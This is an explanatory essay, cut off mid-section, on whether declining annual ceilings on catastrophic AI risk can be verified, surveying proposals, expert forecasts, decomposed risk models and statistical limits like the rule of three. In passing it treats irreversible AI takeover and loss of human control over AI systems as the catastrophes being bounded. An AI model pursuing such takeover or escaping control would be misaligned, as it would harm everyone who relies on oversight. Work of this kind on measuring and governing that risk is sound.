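# Whether declining AI risk ceilings become too small to verify

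## Declining risk ceilings and what it means to verify one

A risk ceiling is a limit on how probable a catastrophe may be over a fixed period. Regulators in several dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Several authors now propose similar limits for AI, where the catastrophe might be human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems.

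The *annual risk* is the probability that a defined catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. A *risk ceiling* is the highest annual risk a rule permits, across all developers unless stated otherwise. A *declining schedule* is a series of yearly ceilings that shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.

### Why the ceiling would have to fall

Suppose a rule permits an annual risk of 1% forever, and the actual risk stays at that limit. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for n years is then 0.99 to the power n, which falls to one half after 69 years, 37% after a century and less than 1% after 500 years. A lower constant limit only delays this decline. At an annual risk of one in ten thousand, the total risk is about 1% over a century but 63% over ten thousand years. Developers might stay far below a constant ceiling, but the rule would still permit a path on which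 catastrophe is nearly certain in the long run.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states the condition in continuous time. The hazard rate is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, and cumulative risk, H, is the area under the hazard curve over all future time. The probability of surviving indefinitely is e^(−H), which is above zero only if H is finite. A hazard rate that stays at a fixed positive level, however low, therefore rules out long-run survival.

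Nor is it enough for the hazard to shrink. One of their examples is a hazard of (1 + t)^(k−2), where t is time and k depends on how fast dangerous technology advances. With k at 0.5 the total is finite. With k at 1.5 the hazard still falls towards zero, but too slowly, and the total grows without limit. (Their policy conclusion, incidentally, runs against slowing technology down, because in their basic model faster progress shortens the time spent in dangerous states. The condition on the hazard holds whichever policy one prefers.)

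For yearly ceilings the argument needs only addition. Write r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on for the annual risks, and c₁, c₂, c₃ for the ceilings. The catastrophe might come first in year 1, or first in year 2, and so on. These cases exclude one another, so the probability that it ever comes is the sum of their probabilities. The probability that it comes first in year n is the chance of having got through all the earlier years, multiplied by rₙ. The chance of getting through is at most 1, so the product is at most rₙ. Hence

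P(catastrophe ever) ≤ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

This holds even if the years are not independent, because each rₙ is conditional on no earlier catastrophe.

The running example is a risk ceiling that starts at 1% in the first year and halves every year after. The yearly ceilings add up to 2%.

| Year | Ceiling | The same, as odds | Sum of ceilings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1% |
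| 2 | 0.5% | 1 in 200 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1 in 400 | 1.75% |
| 8 | 0.0078% | 1 in 12,800 | 1.9922% |
| 15 | 0.000061% | 1 in 1.6 million | 1.9999% |

If the actual risk equaled the ceiling every year, the probability of catastrophe over all time would be about 1.99%, so the sum of the ceilings is a close upper bound. The ceiling drops below one in ten thousand in year 8 and below one in a million in year 15. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the annual probability of an existential catastrophe from natural causes is less than one in 870,000. From year 15, the schedule would permit less risk from AI than that limit.

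Almost all of the 2% falls in the early years. The ceilings from year 8 onwards add up to only one in 6,400, because they keep shrinking. If a regulator stopped tightening at year 8 and held the ceiling at one in ten thousand, the following century alone would permit about another 1%, half as much as the whole declining schedule permits, and later centuries would add more.

The bound also applies to the true risks, not to estimates of them, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the check on each year's risk. If every true annual risk were ten times its ceiling while the paperwork showed compliance, the probability of catastrophe would be about 19%, not 2%.

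### The numbers on the table

*How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, contains the most concrete proposal. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The group prefers a maximum risk threshold if governments have time to prepare it. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the risk each company poses over a coming period, and the government would require every company to stay below a limit, such as 1% existential risk per month.

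The group derives that figure from a scenario that runs from when AI fully automates coding to when it dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group supposes that at full speed this takes 1.5 years and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could lower the risk to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. Spread across three companies, the 40% averages roughly 1% a month each. One can reproduce this number by converting the 40% into a cumulative hazard with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H), which gives H = 0.51, and dividing by 54 company-months (three companies for 18 months) to get 0.95%. Spreading the same 40% over 30 months, as a year's delay would, gives 0.57%.

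The 1% is an average. The group says the monthly maximum would be higher because early months probably carry less risk than late ones. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) turned the scenario into an economic model with a constant ceiling and at most a year of delay, which gives a ceiling of about 1.6% a month per company. He stresses that his numbers are implications of the group's judgments, not estimates.

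Over a year, these limits allow a large risk. Three companies, each at 1% a month, produce a 30% annual risk (1 − 0.99³⁶), and a hazard that stayed at Gan's ceiling for twelve months would give about 45%. Because the limit applies per company, a fourth company would raise the 30% to 38%. The AI Futures Project calls its threshold "enormously high" in one sense and compares it with the aviation figure of one in a billion. It chose the level by asking what the US could achieve alone over a year or two without losing its lead. So the best-known numerical ceiling does not decline, and it is far above one in ten thousand a year.

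Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, bases his ceiling on what people would accept. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if a nuclear meltdown risk of one in ten million a year is acceptable, then the acceptable risk of extinction must be one in 100 million to one in a billion. In testimony that PC Gamer quotes, he gave the higher figure, one in 100 million per year. How far to lower the limit for extinction is a judgment, and his is arguably lenient. Extinction is surely more than a hundred times worse than a meltdown, so a limit lowered in proportion to the harm would be below one in a billion.

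Russell's comparisons with present AI deserve less weight than the limit itself. In the interview he called current systems 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "a factor of 10 to 50 million". Both multiples compare a yearly limit with figures such as 10% or 25% that have no stated period, so neither is a proper ratio of annual risks.

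Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million a year doesn't decline either, but it hardly needs to, because it permits a total risk of only one in ten thousand over ten thousand years. It is about 30 million times stricter than the monthly example, which permits 30% a year. The running example starts between the two and drops below one in 100 million in year 21 and below one in a billion in year 25.

No known law, company policy or published proposal sets a numerical ceiling on AI risk that declines over time. Most company policies lack even an initial number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, including whether a policy defines the maximum risk the company will accept. All twelve scored below 25% on defining such tolerances, often because the policies use words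 like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The paper *CENTRY* (2026) sets out a numerical risk budget, but divides it among the datasets, hardware and models of an AI system, not among years. The declining schedule is therefore best understood as the rule that the survival condition would require, not as one that a legislature is about to pass.

### Estimating, verifying, enforcing

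Estimating a risk means putting a number on it. Verifying a risk ceiling means showing, at a stated level of confidence, that the true risk does not exceed it. Enforcing the ceiling means using fines, refused licences or orders to stop to make developers act on the result.

An assessor can estimate that a risk is below the ceiling without being able to verify it. Suppose that in year 8 she estimates the annual risk at 0.004%, about half the ceiling, but her evidence would fit a risk of 0.1% nearly as well. The regulator can still enforce the rule in some form, either by accepting her estimate or by halting development until better evidence arrives, but these are very different policies. The *smallest verifiable risk* is the lowest annual risk that the available evidence can show a system does not exceed. Once the ceiling drops below that level, an honest assessor cannot certify compliance,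 even for a perfectly safe system.

Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under six rules for slowing AI, and the list shows why a ceiling is harder to check than the others. For a complete pause, the regulator must see that no computing power goes into training or improving models. For a minimum share of safety research, the regulator must see how a company classifies its computing. For a ceiling, the regulator must observe the hazard itself, as third parties assess it. Auditors can count chips and read logs, but they can only infer a hazard. Gan assumes in his model both this inference and the company's compliance, because he asks what a rule can achieve if companies follow it.

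Under the AI Futures Project's scheme, the government would combine several assessors' estimates in a weighted average. The group concedes that companies would press the assessors for low numbers and that nobody could prove an assessor's judgment biased. It also has trouble defining what the assessors should estimate. A late marker of AI takeover, such as a billion deaths, might come after governments had lost the power to intervene. An early one, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own datacentre, is more useful but vaguer and harder to agree on. Assessors who use different markers will give different probabilities even if they agree about everything else. Russell, as quoted by NDTV, advises setting an acceptable level for each type of consequence, which would at least make the definitions explicit.

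How much an unverifiable ceiling matters depends partly on who bears the burden of proof. According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026), a summary of a public webinar, Russell said AI companies argue that they shouldn't face a risk requirement because they don't know how to comply with one. He replied that this argument would fail for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. In his view, a developer that cannot show compliance has not earned permission to proceed. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, sets its limit by what seems attainable, so a ceiling that no company could meet would defeat the limit's purpose.

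### Where an estimate can go wrong

An estimate of AI risk can be wrong because its inputs are wrong. Current estimates disagree widely. Gan compares the 75% in his scenario with a forecast of 25% and survey medians of 5 to 10%, though these figures are for differently defined events. He is more concerned with another input, the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured in units of hazard. In his scenario, the final model without any protection has about 57 times the hazard the ceiling allows. At the productivity he assumes, safety research would need at least 17.2 months to close that gap, and the schedule allows 30. If the true productivity is less than 57% of the assumed value, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

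Better inputs don't help if the reasoning that combines them is wrong. Gan distinguishes the danger of running a model of a given capability, which grows with time, from the danger of each advance to a stronger model, which depends on the size of the advance and not on how long it takes. Without safety research, slowing down increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. If safety research is included, slowing down can reduce both, because later models benefit from what researchers learned in the meantime. His model assumes that the two dangers contribute equally to the risk at full speed and that safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Someone who rejects those assumptions could accept every number he uses and still arrive at a different risk.

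An estimate that omits a pathway to catastrophe will be too low, whereas omitting a safeguard would make it too high, and a missing pathway can't be detected from the calculation itself. Gan's main calculation includes no strategic rival and excludes any danger after the period it covers. Koessler and colleagues observe that a complete risk model would contain every pathway from a risk factor to harm, but that building one is extremely difficult for a general-purpose technology, so companies may have to begin with a few key scenarios. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve company policies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

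*Model uncertainty* covers faulty reasoning and omissions, as distinct from doubt about inputs. An assessor can express doubt about an input as a range and carry that range through to the result, but she can't do this for a pathway that nobody has thought of.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk ceiling is one kind of risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. Most AI companies that set limits instead use a *capability threshold*, which limits what a model can do before extra safety measures become necessary. For example, a company could set a capability threshold that a model must not give a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, or a risk threshold that the annual probability of a mass-casualty attack with the model's help must stay below one in ten thousand. Testers can check the capability threshold by experiment, but whether the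 model meets the risk threshold also depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how competent they are, whether they can get access to the model and how well society has prepared.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the better guide in principle, because society cares about harm, but in 2024 they judged risk estimates "highly unreliable". They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. If risk estimates improve, companies could use risk thresholds more directly in these decisions.

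The sum bound for a declining schedule relies on adding up probabilities from different years, which can't be done with capability levels. A regulator who replaces this year's ceiling with a test of what models can do keeps the guarantee of a 2% total only if a risk model links passing the test to an annual risk below the ceiling. That risk model is open to the same doubts about inputs, reasoning and omissions that made the ceiling hard to verify.

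## How far current estimates of AI risk disagree

Forecasters and modellers have published many estimates of the risk from AI, but few are annual. Most give the probability of some catastrophe by a date such as 2030 or 2100, so comparing them with a yearly ceiling requires converting them to annual probabilities.

If P is the probability of a catastrophe over T years, and the annual risk r is the same in each of those years, then 1 − P = (1 − r)^T, which gives

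r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

For small probabilities this is close to P divided by T, so 1% over five years is about 0.2% a year. This assumes equal risk in every year, which is convenient but probably false. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a similar conversion for pandemics, based on forecasts with several deadlines. Both domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) expected the annual risk from engineered pathogens to be higher in 2030–2050 than before 2030, and to decline after 2050. An average over decades can therefore be below a ceiling while the risk in some of those years is above it.

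### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for the ninth wave of its recurring Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One question was about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert puts the probability by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Slow progress means AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. About four and a half years remained when the experts answered, so the annual probabilities are roughly 2 in 10,000 and 2 in 1,000.

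Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article about the survey also gives the median estimates with no scenario assumed. The experts' medians are 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, and the superforecasters' are 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Because each group answered for three dates, we can calculate an average annual risk for each period, assuming no catastrophe before that period. The table shows these annual risks as chances per 10,000.

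| Group and assumption | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 1.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Experts, no scenario | 6.7 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 22 | 21 | 11 |
| Superforecasters, no scenario | 2.2 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The later columns are rough because the median answers for 2030 and 2050 may come from different people. Still, no row shows anything close to the steady decline that a finite total requires. The experts' figure for the second half of the century is nearly the same as for the next few years. If the running example had started in 2026, its ceiling would be below one in a billion by 2050.

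The Institute describes the step from slow to rapid progress as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the date that matters most to a regulator writing rules now, the increase is more than twelvefold. An expert's near-term estimate can therefore change by a factor of ten just because she changes her mind about how fast AI will improve, even if her view of how dangerous a given AI system is stays the same.

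The slow scenario may not give a floor either. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post about an earlier wave, criticizes even the slowest scenario as extremely aggressive. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the description of AI as a mere assistant, but someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario might well give an estimate below 0.08%.

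Forecasters also disagree about what to count as AI risk. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with roughly 30% in the slow scenario. Some of those who gave high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate. Two people could therefore agree on the chance of an AI-assisted nuclear war but report different numbers for AI risk because only one of them counts such a war as AI risk.

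Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some also expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Their risk forecasts therefore already account for the regulation they expect. A government that decided not to regulate because a forecast was low would remove part of the basis for that forecast.

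Medians also leave out how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, roughly half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty. If the same split holds for forecasts of catastrophe, a chart of everyone's best guess would leave out about half the variation.

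### Other events and missing deadlines

A much-quoted survey of AI researchers gives far higher estimates, but without a time frame. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round by AI Impacts, a research group that has run the survey since 2016. The researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The mean answer to the general question of how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or lower and a quarter gave 25% or higher.

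Without a deadline, these answers can't be converted to annual risks. An answer of 10% means about 1% a year if respondents had a decade in mind, but about 0.1% a year if they had a century in mind. Over a century, the lower quartile would be almost exactly one in ten thousand a year, and the upper quartile about 29 times that.

The survey also shows how much an answer can depend on wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain this 56-year gap. Only 10% of those invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

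GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports on a panel of 272 experts, convened by MIT researchers and the University of Queensland, that assessed 24 categories of AI risk. The panel defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 categories on current trajectories, and for five even with cost-effective mitigations. Qazinform's *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives the deadline as 2030 and the highest estimate as 21.5%, for AI systems acquiring dangerous capabilities. Spread over five years, 10% is about 2% a year and 21.5% is nearly 5%.

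One can't add these estimates together because the categories overlap, as the researchers warn. But even the estimate for one category is high compared with those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and its median superforecaster gave 70%. These work out at about 4% and 5% a year for all kinds of AI-driven events combined, with a death threshold 20,000 times lower than MIT's. The MIT definition also includes damage to democratic norms and social stability, which may account for part of the difference. The rest looks like disagreement between two panels of qualified people.

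Individual estimates widen the range further. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% within a decade, or above 1% a year. Harford contrasts this with the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those figures correspond to less than about 0.1% a year through 2030 and 0.2% a year through 2050. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

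### Estimates built from parts

For narrower dangers, researchers have asked directly for annual probabilities or calculated them from a model. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that probability would change if large language models (LLMs) reached certain capabilities.

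The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a median expert estimate of 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In another scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, which implies a fivefold increase in risk on the experts' own estimates.

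*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) models one pathway, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, also worked on that survey. The model multiplies estimates of how many people have a given level of training, the share of them who could make a virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. It then uses a sixth input, the number of deaths, to convert the probability into expected harm.

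He puts the annual probability at 0.15%, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI gave effective coaching in both laboratory work and planning, and nobody added safeguards, he estimates that it would rise to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave slightly lower estimates of 0.1% (0.01% to 1%), rising to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) under the same conditions.

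The *error factor* is the 95th percentile of an uncertain risk divided by its median. It is about 9 and about 13 for Righetti's two estimates, and 10 and 5.5 for the reviewers'. Righetti's estimates are this uncertain partly because they depend on the share of people with a science degree who would try to make a virus in a given year, which he sets at about 0.03 per million without AI assistance and 0.06 with it. No survey could measure such a rate, and the estimated risk changes in direct proportion to it.

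These intervals cover a single pathway and leave out attacks by states and the use of agents such as anthrax, so the total risk from biological misuse must be higher. Their agreement with other estimates is also weaker support than it seems, because Righetti drew on data from a forecasting survey and his reviewers had his analysis when they gave their own numbers.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on measuring AI risk, has gone further in breaking a risk into parts, building nine models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attacks by the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. The probability of success is calculated from a series of steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. For one scenario, ransomware against a small business, nine security experts estimated how each step would change if attackers had an AI system that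 could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lower and an upper limit, and their confidence that the truth lay between those limits. A simulation then combined the steps into a distribution of annual damage. That distribution is much wider for future AI than for present systems, because experts have seen what today's models can do but have to guess what future ones will do. The result is an estimate of annual damage in dollars for one kind of victim, not an annual probability of catastrophe, and SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

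People disagree about whether this sort of decomposition improves an estimate. Its defenders point out that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on, and some older research on eliciting probabilities supports them. Splitting an estimate into steps also shows which step most affects the total and where two people disagree.

Critics reply that agreement on the parts may be misleading. If experts agree about every step but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how to combine the steps, and a modeller who picks one way of combining them hides that disagreement. SaferAI's models treat the inputs as independent and hold defences constant, but a profitable type of attack would attract more attackers, and heavy losses would prompt victims to defend themselves better. Experts asked directly about total damage can take such reactions into account. However, they may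 be picturing different scenarios, so some of the spread in their answers may come from misunderstanding rather than disagreement.

Nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly on AI risk, so the dispute remains open. The critics have the stronger argument on one point that matters for ceilings. A narrow interval from a decomposed model shows that the inputs are well constrained, assuming the model's structure is right. It doesn't capture model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the structure itself.

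### What debate changed

In a tournament from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether estimates of AI risk differ because forecasters haven't talked to one another. It rewarded the 169 participants for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 at 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. The medians are closer in the 2026 panel, at 5% for experts and 2.4% for superforecasters, but the experts are different people, so the narrower gap doesn't show that anyone was persuaded.

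For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The groups were chosen for their extreme views, so the 170-fold gap overstates the disagreement among forecasters at large, but it does show how far apart careful people can be on the same question.

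Forecasting track records have not yet settled whose estimates to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the 2022 participants on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate overall. Even if one group had clearly done better, its accuracy on events a few years away might be a poor guide to its judgment of a catastrophe that has never happened.

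### Words in place of numbers

AI companies know more about their systems than any outside panel, but their publications describe risk mostly in words rather than numbers. Righetti quotes a 2025 warning that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" make known biological threats. He wrote his report because such warnings don't specify how much the probability of an epidemic would change. He calculates that the annual probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, but a reader of the warning could as easily have assumed an increase a hundred times smaller.

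Ratings such as "low" or "very low" can mean different probabilities to different people. One person may use "very low" for one in a thousand and another for one in a million, and both can sign the same assessment in good faith. British nuclear regulators avoid this by tying the phrase "broadly acceptable" to a stated probability. Until an AI developer does the same for its ratings, no one can tell whether a risk it rates "very low" is above or below a ceiling.

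Independent evaluators have not supplied the missing risk estimates. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, has perhaps the best outside view of the companies and publishes a Frontier Risk Report based partly on information they share with it. The AI Futures Project, whose own scheme depends on outside assessors, notes that the report contains no quantitative risk estimates and that a maximum risk threshold would require them. METR may have left out such estimates out of prudence, because they could imply more precision than the evidence might support.

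### Why a spread of opinions is not a confidence interval

The truth may lie outside the range of expert answers. For instance, the chart in the Institute's summary of the biological study gives 95% intervals for the median answer. These show how much the median might have changed if the Institute had recruited a different set of similar experts. The actual probability of an epidemic could be far outside them.

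A little arithmetic makes the difference plain. Suppose that each forecaster's error, measured on a logarithmic scale, has one part that she shares with everyone else and one part that is her own. With n forecasters, the variance of their average error is

σ²(shared) + σ²(own) / n

Asking more people reduces the effect of individual errors on the average but not the effect of the error they share. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten for individual errors and about three for the shared error, a panel of 100 would report a 95% interval extending a factor of 1.6 either side of its average. The real uncertainty is a factor of ten either side, and it would be nearly the same with 10,000 forecasters. When errors are mostly individual, however, the average may be much more accurate than the spread of answers suggests.

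Forecasters do sometimes share errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares forecasts with the results of a randomised trial in which novices attempted three core laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with LLMs as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the first group and 27% of the second to complete all three. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Virologists, who know the work best, did worse than superforecasters, with a median forecast of 30% for the internet-only group. Most forecasters in the biological study, however, had underestimated AI itself, which passed the virology test years earlier than they expected. These errors push risk estimates in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

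Estimates of existential risk may have nothing to be corrected against. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that these estimates don't come from any validated model or method (*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*). An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the result by 20%. Human extinction through AI has no comparison group. There is also no theory from which to deduce its probability, whereas physics helps people do this for an asteroid impact.

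They conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these numbers. Narayanan still advises the Institute's expert panel and thinks it valuable, because he objects to forecasting existential risk, not to forecasting in general. The argument seems right that the numbers are weakly grounded, but that doesn't make the risk small. Estimates that could be ten times too high could also be ten times too low, and a regulator who has to certify a ceiling needs some way to rule that out.

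### A ceiling of one in ten thousand

The table compares the estimates with a ceiling of one in ten thousand a year. The figures are in chances per 10,000, so each also shows how many times higher than the ceiling the estimate is. Ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Estimate | Event | Annual risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group in the Institute's debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.16 |
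| 2026 panel, experts, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity dies, by 2030 | 1.8 |
| 2026 panel, superforecasters | The same | 2.2 |
| 2026 panel, experts | The same | 6.7 |
| 2026 panel, experts, rapid progress | The same | 22 |
| Concerned group in the Institute's debate | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 30 |
| Hubinger | All humans die within a decade | over 100 |
| Righetti's reviewers, with AI coaching | Epidemic from a lone attacker | 60 (10–330) |
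| Righetti, with AI coaching | The same | 100 (15–1,300) |
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches virologists | Epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 150 |
| MIT panel, each of 18 categories | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or similar, by 2030 | over 200 |

Only the sceptical group's forecast is below the ceiling, by a wide margin. The concerned group's forecast is thirty times the ceiling, so whether AI already complies depends on which group one trusts. How a regulator should combine such forecasts is a separate problem, and averaging them would not resolve the disagreement.

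The superforecasters' 2.2 is harder to judge, because it exceeds the ceiling by a factor of only about two. If it were as uncertain as Righetti's estimates, with a factor of ten either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 22, and an assessor could not show whether the ceiling had been met. The forecast also covers AI worldwide, including developers outside the regulator's power.

For the biological estimates, the ceiling should be compared only with the risk that AI adds, since some risk of a human-caused epidemic would exist without it. In the influenza scenario of Williams and colleagues, safeguards lowered the experts' median estimate to 0.4% a year, close to their starting estimate of 0.3%. The remaining difference of 0.1 percentage points is ten times the ceiling, but so small that rounding in the experts' guesses could explain it.

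## The smallest annual risk that evidence can verify

Forecasts of AI risk differ too widely to show that the annual risk is below one in ten thousand. Other evidence could show this only if it would probably have turned out differently had the risk been higher. A single year without a catastrophe does not meet this condition, because it has a 99% chance of occurring if the annual risk is 1% and a 99.9999% chance if the risk is one in a million.

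The smallest annual risk an assessor can verify depends on whether the evidence is a record of past years, test results, or a model of how a catastrophe could happen.

### Years without a catastrophe

Suppose the annual risk is r in every year. The probability of T years in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − r)^T, which is close to e^(−rT) when r is small. An assessor who wants 95% confidence looks for the value of r at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance:

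e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/T

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the annual risk were higher than 3/T, the chance of at least one catastrophe in T years would have been above 95%. For 99% confidence, 4.6 replaces the 3. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same two multipliers for hours of software operation. Applied to years, the multipliers give the following values:

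| Limit on annual risk | Clean years for 95% confidence | Clean years for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Even the first ceiling of the running example, 1%, would take three centuries to verify this way. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would only show that the annual risk is below about 26%. (The approximation 3/T gives 30%, because r is no longer small.)

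This frequentist bound means that a risk above it would rarely produce such a record, not that there is a 95% probability that the risk is below it. A Bayesian who initially treats all values of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely gets almost the same bound, about 3/(T + 1), and can say there is a 95% probability that r is below it. If she initially favours low risks, her bound will be lower, but some of the reassurance will come from her starting beliefs.

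The rule also holds if the risk varies, but it then bounds the average risk over the period. That bound is of little use for AI, because the average risk over years of weaker systems may be far below next year's risk.

Counting each company's years separately lengthens the record but does not lower the bound on the world's total annual risk. Ten companies with ten clean years each have 100 company-years between them, and if they are alike and independent, the bound on each company's annual risk falls to about 3%. Ten companies at 3% each bring the world total back to 26%. In general, m companies over T years give a bound of 3/(mT) per company, and multiplying by m gives a world total of 3/T, regardless of the number of companies.

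### One accident in 3,839 reactor-years

Nuclear power shows how much pooled evidence can verify when the limit applies to each unit. *Beware of the Assumptions* (Apostolakis, 2014), a talk Apostolakis gave as a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists an objective of at most one core-damage event per 10,000 reactor-years. Core damage means harm to the fuel severe enough that the radioactive material could seriously affect the public if it escaped. American light-water reactors had run for 3,839 reactor-years with one such event, at Three Mile Island.

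These two numbers give a Bayesian mean of 2.6 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with a 5th percentile of 1.4 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile 56 times higher, at 7.8 in 10,000. The frequentist upper bound is higher, at about 12 in 10,000, because one event raises the multiplier from 3 to 4.74. So nearly 4,000 reactor-years from a large and closely watched industry are too few to verify a risk of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

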